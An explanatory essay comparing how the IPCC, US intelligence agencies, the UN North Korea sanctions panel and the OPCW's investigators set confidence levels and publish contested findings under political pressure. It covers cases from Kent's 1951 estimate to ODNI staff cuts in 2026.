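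The panel's rules may let it set a publication date without consensus. In the text that the Geneva Environment Network (2023) reproduces, procedural questions on which consensus is impossible fall under the General Regulations of the World Meteorological Organization, which allow voting. A publication date seems more procedural than scientific, but the panel has kept looking for consensus.

Each failure to agree on the timetable favours the countries that want later reports, because it makes the 2028 dates harder to meet. Without a budget, work on all the reports could have stopped, which may be why governments settled the budget and not the timetable. In Bangkok, Saudi Arabia had warned that putting off the timetable might leave the budget without approval.

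The United States has withdrawn, and Table.Media's *IPCC* (2026) describes the panel's budget as under significant pressure as a result. Skea was less worried, telling Carbon Brief that other countries had stepped in with money during the first Trump administration and showed signs of doing so again. If American delegates stay away in 2027, they won't be there to question confidence terms or point out errors, although the US missed almost the whole Nairobi meeting and still objected at the end.

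### What experts lose by refusing

In Nairobi, governments could withhold their approval but could not stop publication. The authors could therefore refuse a change and still release their findings with the confidence terms they had chosen, though they would lose the approved summary and risk losing political support.

IPCC authors who hold out over a single sentence usually risk having the meeting delete the confidence term, as it did in Brussels. An author who expects that may reasonably settle for a slightly weaker term, but might refuse it on the same evidence if the alternative were publication without approval.

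A government that mainly wants milder wording has a reason to compromise if the experts will otherwise publish their own version. But a government that mainly wants the findings to have no official standing may prefer that the negotiations fail, and weaker wording will not change its position. The US statement in Nairobi looks more like the second case. If so, the experts gave up little by refusing to make concessions, which probably would not have led to an approved summary.

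GEO-7 is only modest support for the idea that a good default protects confidence terms, because it is a single failed approval and the reported disputes were about policy. It shows that experts can publish graded findings on contested subjects after governments refuse to approve a summary, but it leaves open whether the experts would have accepted weaker ratings if refusal had meant deletion.

The IPCC cases don't follow a simple pattern either. Governments could delete text in Paris in 2007, as they could in Brussels, yet the Paris authors refused to weaken "very likely" and the term stayed. IPCC authors also have a partial fallback, because a finding that governments cut from the summary normally remains in the chapters, where fewer people will read it.

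## What intelligence estimates show about agreeing on confidence among agencies

US intelligence agencies also have to agree on the wording of their joint findings, but an agency that disagrees with the others on a confidence level can publish its own level next to theirs. That removes much of the pressure to find a term nobody objects to. However, the agencies all belong to one government, so officials who receive an unwelcome finding may be able to fire the analysts who wrote it, a pressure that IPCC authors don't face.

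### How agencies agree on an estimate

The National Intelligence Council, a body of senior analysts, produces National Intelligence Estimates. It belongs to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the country's 18 intelligence agencies. Best (2010), in *Intelligence Estimates*, and the Belfer Center's *National Intelligence Estimates*, a memo from 2009, describe the usual steps:

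1. Senior policymakers or congressional leaders ask for an estimate. The council's officer for the subject writes the terms of reference, which set the questions, the schedule and who will draft, and the agencies comment on them.
2. One or more analysts write a draft, and the council criticises it before the other agencies see it.
3. In coordination, representatives of the agencies go through the whole text line by line. They also assign a confidence level to each key judgment, after consulting their agencies, and check the quality of the sources with the people who collected the intelligence.
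4. The heads of the agencies, meeting as the National Intelligence Board, review and approve the estimate.
5. The council sends it to the President, senior policymakers and the intelligence committees of Congress.

This normally takes several months, and sometimes more than a year.

Agency representatives negotiate the wording of an intelligence estimate much as governments do in an IPCC plenary, but they also assign the confidence levels. At the IPCC, a separate group of authors chooses the confidence terms before the plenary, and anyone can compare them with the approved ones. Drafts of intelligence estimates usually stay secret, so outsiders can rarely tell whether a confidence level went up or down in the meeting.

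The law requires estimates to include agencies' alternate views "whenever the Council considers appropriate". Under the law, the council therefore decides whether readers see a disagreement, though agencies have recorded many dissents in footnotes or in the main text. The conclusions are the director's official position, even if the director personally disagrees with them. Best quotes Robert Gates, a former deputy head of the CIA, as writing that his late director, William Casey, had more than once approved an estimate he disagreed with and given policymakers his own view separately.

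Agencies may still compromise even when they can dissent. John McLaughlin, who had overseen the estimates, told 9/11 Commission staff that negotiation waters down judgments. Other officials told the same staff that coordination brings disagreements to the surface. Both accounts can be right, because an agency may dissent only on the judgments it cares about and give way on the rest.

Agencies also have interests of their own, for instance when a judgment about a threat affects the size of the armed forces. One of the best-known cases is the 1967 dispute over enemy strength in Vietnam. *What They Want to Hear* (Curlee, 2026) describes how General William Westmoreland reduced the estimates to show progress, over the objections of the CIA analyst Samuel Adams. The estimate the agencies agreed on that November described the part-time village militias, which were central to the dispute, in words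 and gave no number for them. Westmoreland later maintained that the militias were not a real fighting force, which would make the dispute one about whom to count. Either way, the agencies settled it by leaving out the figure they could not agree on, much as the IPCC's delegations did in Brussels.

### Probability terms and confidence levels

ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) is the directive that sets the vocabulary for all the agencies. Analysts can choose between two sets of probability terms with the same percentages:

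| First set | Second set | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

These ranges meet at the edges but do not overlap. If analysts put a probability at 90%, calling the outcome "likely" would misstate their view, because "likely" stops at 80% in intelligence estimates, whereas the IPCC's "likely" includes 90%. An agency that wants a weaker term therefore has to argue that the probability is lower.

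Confidence levels are looser. ODNI requires analysts to explain what their confidence rests on, such as the quality and quantity of the sources, but the directive does not define "high", "moderate" or "low". Published estimates usually explain the levels on a separate page. The 2007 estimate on Iran, in which the agencies judged "with high confidence" that the country had halted its nuclear weapons programme in 2003, has typical definitions:

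| Level | Meaning, in short |
|---|---|
| High | The information is of high quality, or the issue allows a solid judgment. The judgment could still be wrong. |
| Moderate | The information is credible and plausible, but not good enough or well enough corroborated for a higher level. |
| Low | The information is questionable, fragmentary or poorly corroborated, or there are serious concerns about the sources. |

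Two agencies can read the same file and reasonably disagree about whether it is "well enough corroborated". A paper from the National Intelligence University (2024) called for "serious thought" about refining or replacing confidence levels.

ODNI also forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood term in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. But a former analyst recalls in The Cipher Brief that, of the thousands of assessments they had written and edited, only a tiny percentage used the official probability scale, and that analysts often wrote "likely" without having a percentage in mind. If that is common, the fixed percentage ranges do less to protect a term's meaning than they seem to.

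### "Serious possibility" in 1951

The case for putting numbers on such words goes back to a March 1951 estimate of whether the Soviet Union's allies would invade Yugoslavia, which had broken with Moscow. The agencies agreed that an attack that year was a "serious possibility".

Sherman Kent, a historian who helped run the office that produced the estimate, described what happened next in a 1964 essay, *Words of Estimative Probability*. A few days later, a State Department official asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, because he and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the members of his board, who had all accepted the wording, what they had meant. Their answers were spread between about 20% and about 80%.

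The board members had not bargained over those odds, because none of them knew the others disagreed. They could agree on the phrase because it was vague enough for each to keep his own view. On ODNI's present scale, 20% is the boundary between "very unlikely" and "unlikely", and 80% is the boundary between "likely" and "very likely", so the same people would have had to argue or split. The invasion never came, but that doesn't show who was right, because even an event with a 65% chance fails to happen about one time in three.

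Kent wanted estimators to attach ranges of odds to their words, and many of his colleagues resisted. ODNI's scale does roughly this for probability, but confidence levels still have no numbers. Several agencies could agree on "moderate confidence" and differ as widely about what it means as Kent's board did about its own wording. The IPCC's confidence terms, which have had no numbers since 2010, allow the same disagreement.

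### Different confidence levels on the origin of COVID-19

In 2021 President Biden asked the agencies to look again at whether the COVID-19 pandemic had started with an infected animal or with an accident connected to a laboratory. They did not agree, and the unclassified summary that ODNI released that August set out the split. The summary did not name the agencies on each side, but most of the names came out later:

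| Who | Position in August 2021 | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Council and four agencies | Natural origin most likely, low confidence | Natural origin most likely, as of June 2023 |
| FBI | Laboratory incident most likely, moderate confidence | Unchanged |
| Department of Energy | Undecided | Laboratory incident most likely, reportedly with low confidence, 2023 |
| CIA | Undecided | Research-related origin more likely, low confidence, January 2025 |
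| One other agency | Undecided | Undecided, as of June 2023 |

The agencies agreed that both explanations were plausible. If the rules had required one text without dissent, readers might have learned only this. They would not have known that the FBI leaned one way with moderate confidence, while most of the others either leaned the other way with very little confidence or did not lean either way.

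According to the 2021 summary, the agencies disagreed mainly because they gave different weight to intelligence reports, scientific papers and the gaps in both. So even with no foreign governments involved, the evidence was compatible with several confidence levels, and each agency's choice depended partly on what it usually treated as good evidence.

Some members of Congress suspected improper influence. In 2023 two Republican committee chairmen reported a whistleblower's allegation that the CIA had offered analysts money to move from the laboratory explanation to "undecided", which the agency denied. In January 2025 the CIA judged the laboratory explanation more likely, two days after John Ratcliffe, who had long favoured it, became the agency's director. But officials said the work had begun under the previous administration, and the CIA gave its new position the lowest available confidence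 level, although it could have claimed more if it had simply wanted to please him.

The published sentences also come close to breaking ODNI's drafting rule, because finding "with low confidence" that something was "most likely" combines a rating of the evidence with what looks like a rating of how likely the outcome was. Readers who see only "most likely" will think the agencies knew more than they did.

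The agencies split again over China and the 2020 US election. In a joint assessment published in March 2021, they had high confidence that China had not tried to change the outcome. The council's officer for cyber issues disagreed, judging with moderate confidence that China had taken at least some steps against Donald Trump. The published text includes this minority view and the reasons for it. Ratcliffe, then Director of National Intelligence, had already sided with the minority in a letter that January. He cited the agencies' ombudsman, who had found that analysts on China seemed reluctant to call its actions interference, partly because they disliked the administration's policies.

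In July 2026 Trump said in a televised address that China had interfered, and the White House declassified many documents to support the claim. Curlee, a former intelligence official in Trump's White House and a severe critic of the administration, objects that analysts had not put these raw reports through the checks they apply before reaching a judgment. By releasing raw reports, a government can bypass a confidence level it dislikes without asking any agency to change it.

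### The 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons

In the autumn of 2002, shortly before a vote on war, Congress asked for an estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, and the agencies finished it in less than a month. They stated with high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was continuing its programmes, including the nuclear one. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme.

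The estimate did contain dissents. The State Department's intelligence bureau did not think the evidence showed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The Energy Department, which employed the government's specialists in uranium centrifuges, thought the aluminium tubes Iraq was buying were probably not for centrifuges, but it accepted on other grounds that the nuclear programme was under way. The majority overrode the department that knew most about the tubes, because knowing more about a technical question does not give an agency more weight when agencies coordinate an estimate.

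The inquiries found faults in how the agencies had reached their confidence. In 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that most of the main judgments either overstated the underlying intelligence or had no support in it. According to the Belfer Center's summary of the committee's report, groupthink led analysts to read ambiguous evidence as conclusive, and nobody used the formal procedures for challenging assumptions. In a few important places, analysts also built new judgments on earlier ones without carrying over the uncertainty.

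Two linked estimates illustrate that last error. Suppose one judgment has an 80% chance of being right, and a second has an 80% chance if the first is right. The chance that both are right is 64%, but an analyst who treats the first as settled will report 80%. Confidence can rise this way without anyone applying pressure. Line-by-line coordination may not catch the error, because each sentence can look reasonable by itself.

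Haste made the dissents harder to find. The State Department's doubts about a report that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa ended up, apparently by accident, in a passage about aluminum tubes, far from the text they concerned. The public saw much less of the disagreement than Congress did, because the unclassified paper the CIA released in October 2002 left out several caveats and did not name the dissenting agencies. The secret estimate said the agencies had "little specific information" on Iraq's chemical stockpile before giving a figure for its size. The public paper kept an estimate of the size but left out that caveat.

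People still dispute whether officials pressed the analysts. The Senate committee found no evidence that officials had coerced anyone to change a judgment. A presidential commission, led by the former senator Charles Robb and the judge Laurence Silberman, reached the same conclusion in 2005 but added that the climate had not encouraged analysts to doubt the conventional view. Three Democrats on the Senate committee thought its report had played down the pressure. They cited the CIA's ombudsman, who had told the committee that the "hammering" on analysts was harder than any he had seen in 32 years. Curlee puts more of the blame on a Pentagon office that sent raw reports to senior officials outside the normal channels.

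An analyst can truthfully tell an inquiry that nobody ordered a change and still have worked for months knowing which answer was welcome. So the findings about direct orders are more convincing than any broader claim that politics played no part. But analysts in several other countries also believed that Iraq had such weapons, which suggests that much of the error would have happened without political pressure.

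The Iraq estimate also shows why agreement should not be treated as evidence. Most of the agencies agreed on a level of confidence that was far too high, although people who worry about approval by consensus mostly expect it to weaken findings. The text included the dissent that came closest to the truth.

### High and moderate confidence on Russia

In December 2016 President Obama asked for an assessment of Russian activity in that year's presidential election, to be finished before he left office in January. The CIA, the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, wrote it. All three agreed that Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, had ordered a campaign to influence the election and had wanted to harm Hillary Clinton. They also agreed that Putin had "aspired" to help Donald Trump win, but the CIA and FBI had high confidence in this and the NSA only moderate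 confidence. The public version, released on 6 January 2017, gives both confidence levels.

Mike Rogers, then head of the NSA, later told senators that this was an honest difference of opinion. The judgment rested on fewer and weaker sources than the others, and Rogers wanted more before expressing high confidence. The definitions of the confidence levels call for this kind of reason. The agencies kept the sentence and reported their difference, though they could have dropped it or agreed on an intermediate confidence level.

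In a review released in July 2025, the CIA (2025) found that the main authors wrote the draft in under a week, and that formal coordination with colleagues took under two days. Most other participants first saw the draft and the most sensitive reports at, or just before, the only in-person meeting, a line-by-line review on 19 December. Several said they felt "jammed". Rogers then wrote to John Brennan, the CIA's director, that NSA analysts were not "fully comfortable" with the time they had been given. James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, replied that it was essential for the agencies to be "on the same page", according to emails that ODNI released in August 2025. The NSA signed the assessment but kept its lower confidence level.

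The reviewers also thought that the evidence did not justify the CIA and FBI's high confidence in the "aspired" judgment. Two senior CIA managers responsible for Russia had asked Brennan to remove it because they thought it was weakly supported and the paper did not need it. Ratcliffe, by then head of the CIA, said in the agency's announcement that agency heads had "created a politically charged environment". The Senate Intelligence Committee had reached a much more favourable view in an earlier, bipartisan inquiry. It called the assessment sound and considered the different confidence levels reasonable, and analysts told it that they had been under no political pressure.

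These two reviews conflict less than their authors' statements do. The CIA's reviewers did not reject the assessment as a whole, and Curlee, who criticizes how Ratcliffe used their review, accepts that it identified real problems with the timetable and with restricted access to the evidence. Ratcliffe had a political interest in the result, since the assessment had angered the president who appointed him. Trump also tended to confuse its findings with the separate question of whether his campaign had colluded with Russia, as Richard Betts notes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Intelligence Community's Politicization*. But the complaint that one judgment carried too much confidence is plausible, and the NSA's dissent at the time is the best support for it. The agencies published their split in 2017, so readers could see which judgment was the weakest, more than eight years before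 the CIA's review.

### Pressure over Venezuela

Soon after Trump returned to office in January 2025, the White House asked the National Intelligence Council whether Venezuela's government was directing the criminal gang Tren de Aragua to enter the United States. Curlee, who passed on the request as a White House official, writes that the question closely matched the legal conditions of the Alien Enemies Act of 1798. The administration invoked that law in March to deport Venezuelans it accused of belonging to the gang.

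The council wrote a classified assessment in February, and a second document in April concluded that the government of Nicolás Maduro "probably" had no policy of cooperating with the gang and was not directing its movement to the United States. FBI analysts agreed but thought some Venezuelan officials were helping gang members migrate, and the April document recorded their view. The *New York Times* had reported in March that the agencies held the February conclusion with moderate confidence because they had limited information about the gang.

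In between, Joe Kent, acting chief of staff to Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard, asked for changes. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) quotes an April email, first reported by the *Times*, in which he called for "some rewriting" and more analysis "so this document is not used against the DNI or POTUS" (Gabbard or the president). The main finding remained. In May, after the document became public, Gabbard dismissed the council's acting chair, Mike Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof, who each had more than 25 years of experience.

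Gabbard's office told PBS that the director was ending the "weaponization and politicization" of intelligence and that the two had opposed Trump, though it gave no examples. It has defended close review of the council's work as normal. Political leaders can legitimately ask analysts to look again, and the FBI's partial dissent was a reasonable ground for more work on the links between officials and the gang. But the reason Joe Kent gave in his email was how opponents might use the document, and ODNI's standards forbid shaping an assessment for a political purpose. Curlee, who calls the dismissal a purge, is a committed critic and took part in the events. The email is stronger evidence because it came from the official making the request.

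None of this changed the April text, but it is more likely to affect later ones because analysts now know what can happen to people who stand by an unwelcome conclusion. Intelligence officials told Axios they feared that colleagues would censor themselves. If an analyst writes "low confidence" where the evidence supports "moderate", or never proposes the judgment at all, there will be no email to release. IPCC authors leave the same gap in the record when they omit findings they expect governments to reject, though defending a sentence doesn't put their jobs at risk.

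### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The written standards have barely changed. In July 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' list of the agencies' directives still showed January 2015 as the date of the analytic standards. Later amendments covered matters such as training and the ombudsman, and did not change the probability terms.

The review process has changed much more than the standards themselves. By June 2025, every report from the council needed approval from Gabbard or her deputy, William Ruger, according to an official quoted by Axios. ODNI replied that such reviews were normal but confirmed it had made them more thorough since the dismissals. A former council member had never heard of the director's office intervening that much, and another official said the flow of reports had slowed to "a trickle".

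The CIA pulled back too. *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* (Banco and Landay, 2026) reports that the agency stopped co-authoring the council's assessments in 2025, amid tensions with Gabbard's office, and that fewer reports were combining the agencies' views. The CIA has recently resumed work on some assessments. When an agency stays away instead of publishing a dissent, readers don't learn what it thinks or why, and the agencies may look more united than they are.

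The council then lost many of its people. Gabbard left in June 2026, and Bill Pulte, a housing regulator with no background in intelligence, took over for a few weeks. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New acting intel czar Bill Pulte starts trimming staff as Trump urged* (2026), about 20 staff left the council or lost their posts, including senior officers for Russia, China and Europe. Ruger went on administrative leave. Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, denied that there were mass firings at ODNI and welcomed the return of several dozen officers to their home agencies. Some former officials thought ODNI was too large but objected to how the administration was cutting it.

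Jay Clayton became director in August. Palmer (2026), in *Secret Chaos Inside Trump's Spy Agency Exposed*, cites a report that Clayton wants to return the office to its traditional work of coordinating the agencies. NBC News, quoted in Political Wire's *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts* (2026), reports that he has asked some former staff to come back. It is too early to tell whether the council will again produce estimates the way Best described in 2010.

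### Who can block and who decides

| | IPCC summary | National Intelligence Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Who negotiates the text | Government delegations, with the authors present | Representatives of the intelligence agencies |
| Who chooses the confidence level | Authors propose it, and delegations can dispute it | The agencies' representatives |
| Who can block it | A persistent delegation can delay a term and sometimes get it deleted | One agency can dissent but normally cannot stop the text; the director can |
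| Who has the last word | The meeting, by consensus | The agency heads and the director |
| Can readers see a split? | Allowed, but governments avoid it | Yes, and agencies have often used this |
| Who reads it | Anyone | Officials and some members of Congress, unless the government declassifies it |

Both sets of rules allow disagreement, but agencies publish theirs and governments rarely do, partly because a dissenting agency has less to lose. Its readers are mostly officials who expect agencies to differ, and a good dissent can help its reputation, as the State Department's did after Iraq. A government named in an IPCC footnote looks isolated to an international audience. Agencies also have analysts who can give reasons for a different confidence level, while a delegation may have only instructions from its government.

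Intelligence estimates also involve far fewer parties. The COVID-19 summary could give the views of eight agencies and the council in a few sentences. More than a hundred governments could not each attach a confidence level to every finding, although they could probably do so for one or two disputed sentences.

The director's position has no real equivalent at the IPCC. An IPCC chair can steer a meeting but cannot dismiss the authors or hold back an approved summary because a president dislikes it. The right to dissent protects confidence levels better than consensus does when directors leave the analysts alone. It is much less protection against a director who wants a different answer, because a dissenting agency still depends on the director's office to publish its view.

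## What happens to expert findings that accuse a state

IPCC authors can report that people have warmed the planet without naming the countries most responsible. Investigators of sanctions violations or chemical attacks usually have to name someone, and the accused is often a powerful state or an ally of one. Formally, states do not approve the text of these reports, but some have influenced it anyway, and others have targeted the investigators' mandate, staff and funding.

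### How the UN's North Korea panel wrote its reports

When the UN Security Council imposes sanctions on a country, it often sets up a panel of experts to report on violations. According to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel*, the panel on North Korea dated from 2009 and had eight members, whom the UN Secretary-General appointed. It assisted a sanctions committee on which all 15 members of the Council sit. Twice a year, a report went through roughly these steps:

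1. The experts gathered evidence from governments and public sources, and gave anyone they planned to name a chance to reply.
2. They agreed on the text by consensus.
3. They sent it in confidence to the committee, where governments discussed it.
4. They submitted the report, sometimes with changes, to the Security Council.
5. The UN published it unless a Council member objected. In 2018 members had two days to do so.

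North Korea had no vote at any stage, but Russia and China each had an expert on the panel and a delegate on the committee. Eric Penton-Voak, a former British diplomat who coordinated the panel from 2021 to 2023, writes in 38 North's *Imagining a Future for the DPRK Panel of Experts Monitoring Regime* (2024) that the Russian and Chinese experts could keep whole investigations out of the reports and remove analysis their governments disliked. Governments also became less willing to give the panel intelligence for later reports because those experts' objections kept it from using the best material.

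Western governments applied pressure too. In *Insights From the UN Panel of Experts on North Korea*, Wit (2024) interviewed Stephanie Kleine-Ahlbrandt, the panel's American finance expert from 2015 to 2019. She had dismayed the US mission by writing about how sanctions obstructed aid groups. She also dismayed Western countries by reporting that SWIFT, the Belgium-based service banks use to send payment messages, still served North Korean banks under UN sanctions. Both findings were published, so pressure didn't always work.

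Kleine-Ahlbrandt says the reports became "shorter and more diluted" as governments pressed harder, though the experts kept some material by moving it to the annexes. She thinks the quality of the work did not decline and that the panel mainly lost the ability to publish all of it. Readers of IPCC reports face a similar problem when a finding stays in a chapter but disappears from the summary.

The experts could also record a disagreement. In 2022 they agreed on the humanitarian consequences of sanctions but not on how to describe them, according to NK News' *UN report betrays infighting over humanitarian impact of North Korea sanctions* (2022). Two members objected to the heading "the unintended impact of sanctions", and two wanted "adverse consequences". The draft noted that two unnamed experts regretted the absence of some analysis.

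None of these disputes was about a confidence term. Sanctions panels work to standards of evidence and have no common confidence scale like the IPCC's. Experts who contributed to *Compendium*, a review of UN sanctions, wanted clearer public rules on those standards, and some pointed to guidance that a Council working group had issued in 2006. PassBlue (2018), a news site that covers the UN, blamed nearly all the lapses in panels' standards on pressure from the Council's five permanent members. Without a fixed scale, a government that disliked a finding had no defined term to negotiate down, but it could press the experts to reword the finding, move it to an annex or drop it.

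### The amended report of 2018

In early August 2018 the North Korea panel sent its midterm report to the committee. The US said this original version cited "a massive increase" in illicit ship-to-ship transfers of petroleum and included alleged violations involving Russians (Lederer, 2018, *US accuses Russia of altering North Korea sanctions report*). Russia blocked publication at the end of the month. A diplomatic source quoted in The Daily Star's *US anger at Russia changes to UN N Korea report* said Russia disputed the finding that North Korea had exceeded that year's limit on oil imports.

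The panel then took some of Russia's proposed amendments into account before submitting the report to the Council. According to the *DPRK/Non-proliferation Briefing* (2018) from Security Council Report, an organisation that follows the Council, the US objected during the two-day period, and the amended report was not released beyond the Council. The US ambassador, Nikki Haley, wanted the original instead. The report was still unpublished at the end of October, according to the organisation's *November 2018 Monthly Forecast* (2018).

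The two governments argued in public about the changes to the report on 17 September. The United Nations' *United States, Russian Federation Trade Accusations of Interference in Expert Panel’s Report* summarises the meeting. Haley said parts of the report had been removed because of Russian interference. The Russian ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, denied applying pressure and said that the first version had ignored Russia's legitimate concerns. He also pointed out that the experts, including the American, had signed the new version.

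Nebenzia's last point is serious but not conclusive, because the American expert may have thought the amendments were fair or may have preferred a weaker report to none. The same doubt arises when IPCC authors consent to a change. It is harder to resolve here because the UN published neither version, so outsiders could not compare them as they can compare IPCC drafts. The public accounts describe disputed and missing findings but do not mention any change in how certain the experts said they were.

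The government defending the experts' original text was the last to block the report, which also kept undisputed findings from the public. China's concerns had similarly kept the panel's 2010–2011 final report from being published. Where publication requires consensus, a state can suppress a report because it finds the text too harsh or because someone else has softened it.

### How the panel lost its mandate

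By 2019 governments were also trying to influence who sat on the panel. Kleine-Ahlbrandt recalls that the US tried to bring in someone who had represented it on the sanctions committee. China then replaced its expert with an official who reported directly to its foreign ministry, and other countries did the same. An expert who answers to a ministry can raise the ministry's objections while the panel is still drafting, so the government has less need to raise them in the committee.

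NK News' *Ex-UN expert says China, Russia sabotaging North Korea sanctions investigations* reports that Penton-Voak had to give up his post in 2023 after the permanent members disagreed about his role. The US Institute of Peace's *With Russia's U.N. Veto, Where Do North Korea Sanctions Go From Here?* adds that China had made the panel's survival depend on replacing him. Losing the post gives him a personal reason to criticise China and Russia, though Kleine-Ahlbrandt's account supports much of his.

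The Council had to renew the panel's mandate every year, and for 14 years it did so unanimously. In March 2024 the Council postponed the vote for several days of further talks, which produced no new text. Russia vetoed the renewal on 28 March, while thirteen members voted in favour and China abstained.

The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee* gives both sides' explanations for Russia's opposition to renewing the panel. Russia called the panel a Western "weapon" that relied on newspaper headlines and poor photographs. It also wanted the sanctions reviewed. South Korea's representative said Russia had demanded, as a condition for renewing the panel, that the sanctions expire after a year. The US thought the real reason was that the panel had begun to report Russia's own violations, while Russia was obtaining North Korean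 weapons for its war in Ukraine.

Russia probably had both motives. Penton-Voak concedes that the panel relied on Western information, but says it checked this information and repeatedly asked Russia and China for their own, which they never provided. RUSI's *Russia Just Gutted the UN Panel of Experts on North Korea*, by another former finance expert on the panel, points out that Russia's own expert had agreed to the reports, which counts against Russia's complaint about bias.

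The panel did report on Russia, which suggests that the Russian expert had less power over the text than Penton-Voak's account implies. The expert may have judged that blocking every damaging passage was not worth the consequences, or the other experts may have found wording that was hard to refuse. Russia had some influence over the text but still ended the panel, which closed on 30 April 2024.

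### The governments that took over the monitoring

Eleven governments, including the US, Japan and South Korea, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) in October 2024 to continue the work outside the UN. Russia and China are not members, so neither can block a report.

Former panel members had disagreed about whether monitoring from outside the UN could work. Penton-Voak thought it would be better because states with no interest in the sanctions would lose their say. Kleine-Ahlbrandt thought an outside body would lack credibility and legal authority. Penton-Voak had proposed independent investigators whose contracts would require them to be objective, and who might step aside from cases involving their own countries. The MSMT is instead a group of governments, all of which support the sanctions.

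MSMT's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (September 2026) accuses China, Russia and others of hosting North Korean workers they should have sent home by 2019. The MSMT gave 35 countries advance notice. It printed replies that contained substantive new information or described action against the practice, so a simple denial might not be printed.

The MSMT does use a confidence term, but applies it only once, to the whole report. It says the media reports it cites fit its own understanding of the labour programme, "lending high confidence to the assertions herein". The published argument is weak because agreement with what the governments already believed is not independent evidence, though they may have good intelligence that they cannot publish. A single rating also hides differences between findings. For example, the MSMT estimates that 20,000 to 70,000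 of the workers are in China, and it can reasonably be very confident that workers are there but much less sure how many there are.

North Korea did not argue over the rating but called the MSMT a US-backed "ghost group" (Hou, 2026, *North Korea denounces MSMT as ‘ghost group’ over its overseas labor findings*). In late October the eleven governments and the European Union welcomed new US, Australian and EU sanctions (The Korea Times, 2026, *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'*). These sanctions come from governments that already accepted the findings. The UN committee still exists, but by Penton-Voak's account it had not acted since 2017 on any of the old panel's recommendations about enforcing UN sanctions.

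### The joint investigation of chemical attacks in Syria

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the treaty that bans chemical weapons. During the war in Syria, its Fact-Finding Mission could establish whether someone had used chemical weapons, but not who had. From 2015, the UN–OPCW Joint Investigative Mechanism had to identify those responsible.

In its reports from 2016, the joint mechanism graded its evidence as sufficient, substantial or overwhelming. Its investigators could assign a grade without Syria's or Russia's agreement, but they needed the Security Council to renew their mandate. According to The Trench, a website on chemical and biological disarmament, they usually found Syrian forces responsible. In autumn 2017 they blamed Syria for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun, and in November Russia vetoed the renewal.

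The mechanism's findings stayed on record after the veto, but nobody was left to investigate later attacks. Supporters of a new investigation therefore took the matter to the OPCW's member states, none of which has a veto there.

### How the OPCW's team reaches and publishes a finding

The UK and 11 other countries asked for a special session, which met in June 2018 (Sanders-Zakre, 2018, *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame*). SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms control, records that delegates defeated five proposed amendments and then adopted the UK's draft by 82 votes to 24, well over two-thirds of the votes cast, with 26 abstentions.

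The OPCW's 2018 decision *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* instructed the organisation's staff, the Technical Secretariat, to identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. The Secretariat created the Investigation and Identification Team to do this. It sends the team's reports to the OPCW's Executive Council and the UN Secretary-General "for their consideration", and the decision does not provide for states to approve or edit them.

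According to its fifth report (OPCW, 2026), the team names a perpetrator when there are "reasonable grounds to believe" that a party was responsible, which requires a sufficient and reliable body of information. This is a lower standard than criminal courts use to convict. The team establishes facts, but the member states make the final decision on whether a state has violated the treaty. Nuclear safeguards have the same division of labour.

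The report covers an attack on the town of Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016. The team concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped at least one chlorine cylinder, injuring 35 people whom the team could name and affecting dozens more. The team assessed 53 witness statements and 13 samples, and experts simulated more than 40,000 trajectories to test how the cylinder might have arrived.

The team also tested explanations that would have cleared the government, including that someone had placed an empty cylinder at the scene and filmed people pretending to be ill. It considered the former Syrian authorities' argument that a chemical attack in such an open area would have been militarily pointless. It found no concrete information to support these positions. An accused state can therefore influence the conclusion by supplying evidence, but it cannot negotiate the wording of that conclusion.

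The former government refused to let the team into Syria. After President Bashar al-Assad fled in December 2024, the new authorities gave the team access to the country and to official documents, the first time Syria had cooperated with one of the team's investigations. The fifth report came out in January 2026, when Syria's government had no reason to defend its predecessor, so it is a poor test of whether the team can withstand pressure. The first report, from April 2020, is a better test because Assad was still in power when the team found reasonable grounds to believe that his air force had used sarin twice and chlorine once in the town of Ltamenah.

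The team has always used the same standard, including when it identified Islamic State as the perpetrator of a mustard gas attack. A single threshold makes the wording harder to bargain over, but it gives readers less information than the joint mechanism's three grades did. "Reasonable grounds" covers both a case that barely meets the standard and one with overwhelming evidence, and readers have to read the report to find out which it is.

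### How states voted on the response

The team's opponents could not edit its reports, but they could challenge its powers and funding. In November 2018, OPCW members rejected a proposal to curb the new mandate by 82 votes to 30. The Moscow Times (2018) reports that Russia and its allies also challenged the organisation's budget, which members usually adopt by consensus. Members had to vote on the budget for the first time.

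Fadel Abdulghany, who writes for the Syrian Network for Human Rights, a group that documents abuses in the war, describes how states then responded to the findings (Abdulghany, in *The Restoration of Syria’s Institutional Rights*). In July 2020 the Executive Council voted to give Syria 90 days to declare its remaining chemical weapons, disclose the facilities behind the Ltamenah attacks and correct its earlier declaration. Syria did not comply, and in April 2021 the member states suspended its rights to vote, stand for election to the Council and hold office in the organisation. According to Newsday, they had never imposed this penalty on a member before.

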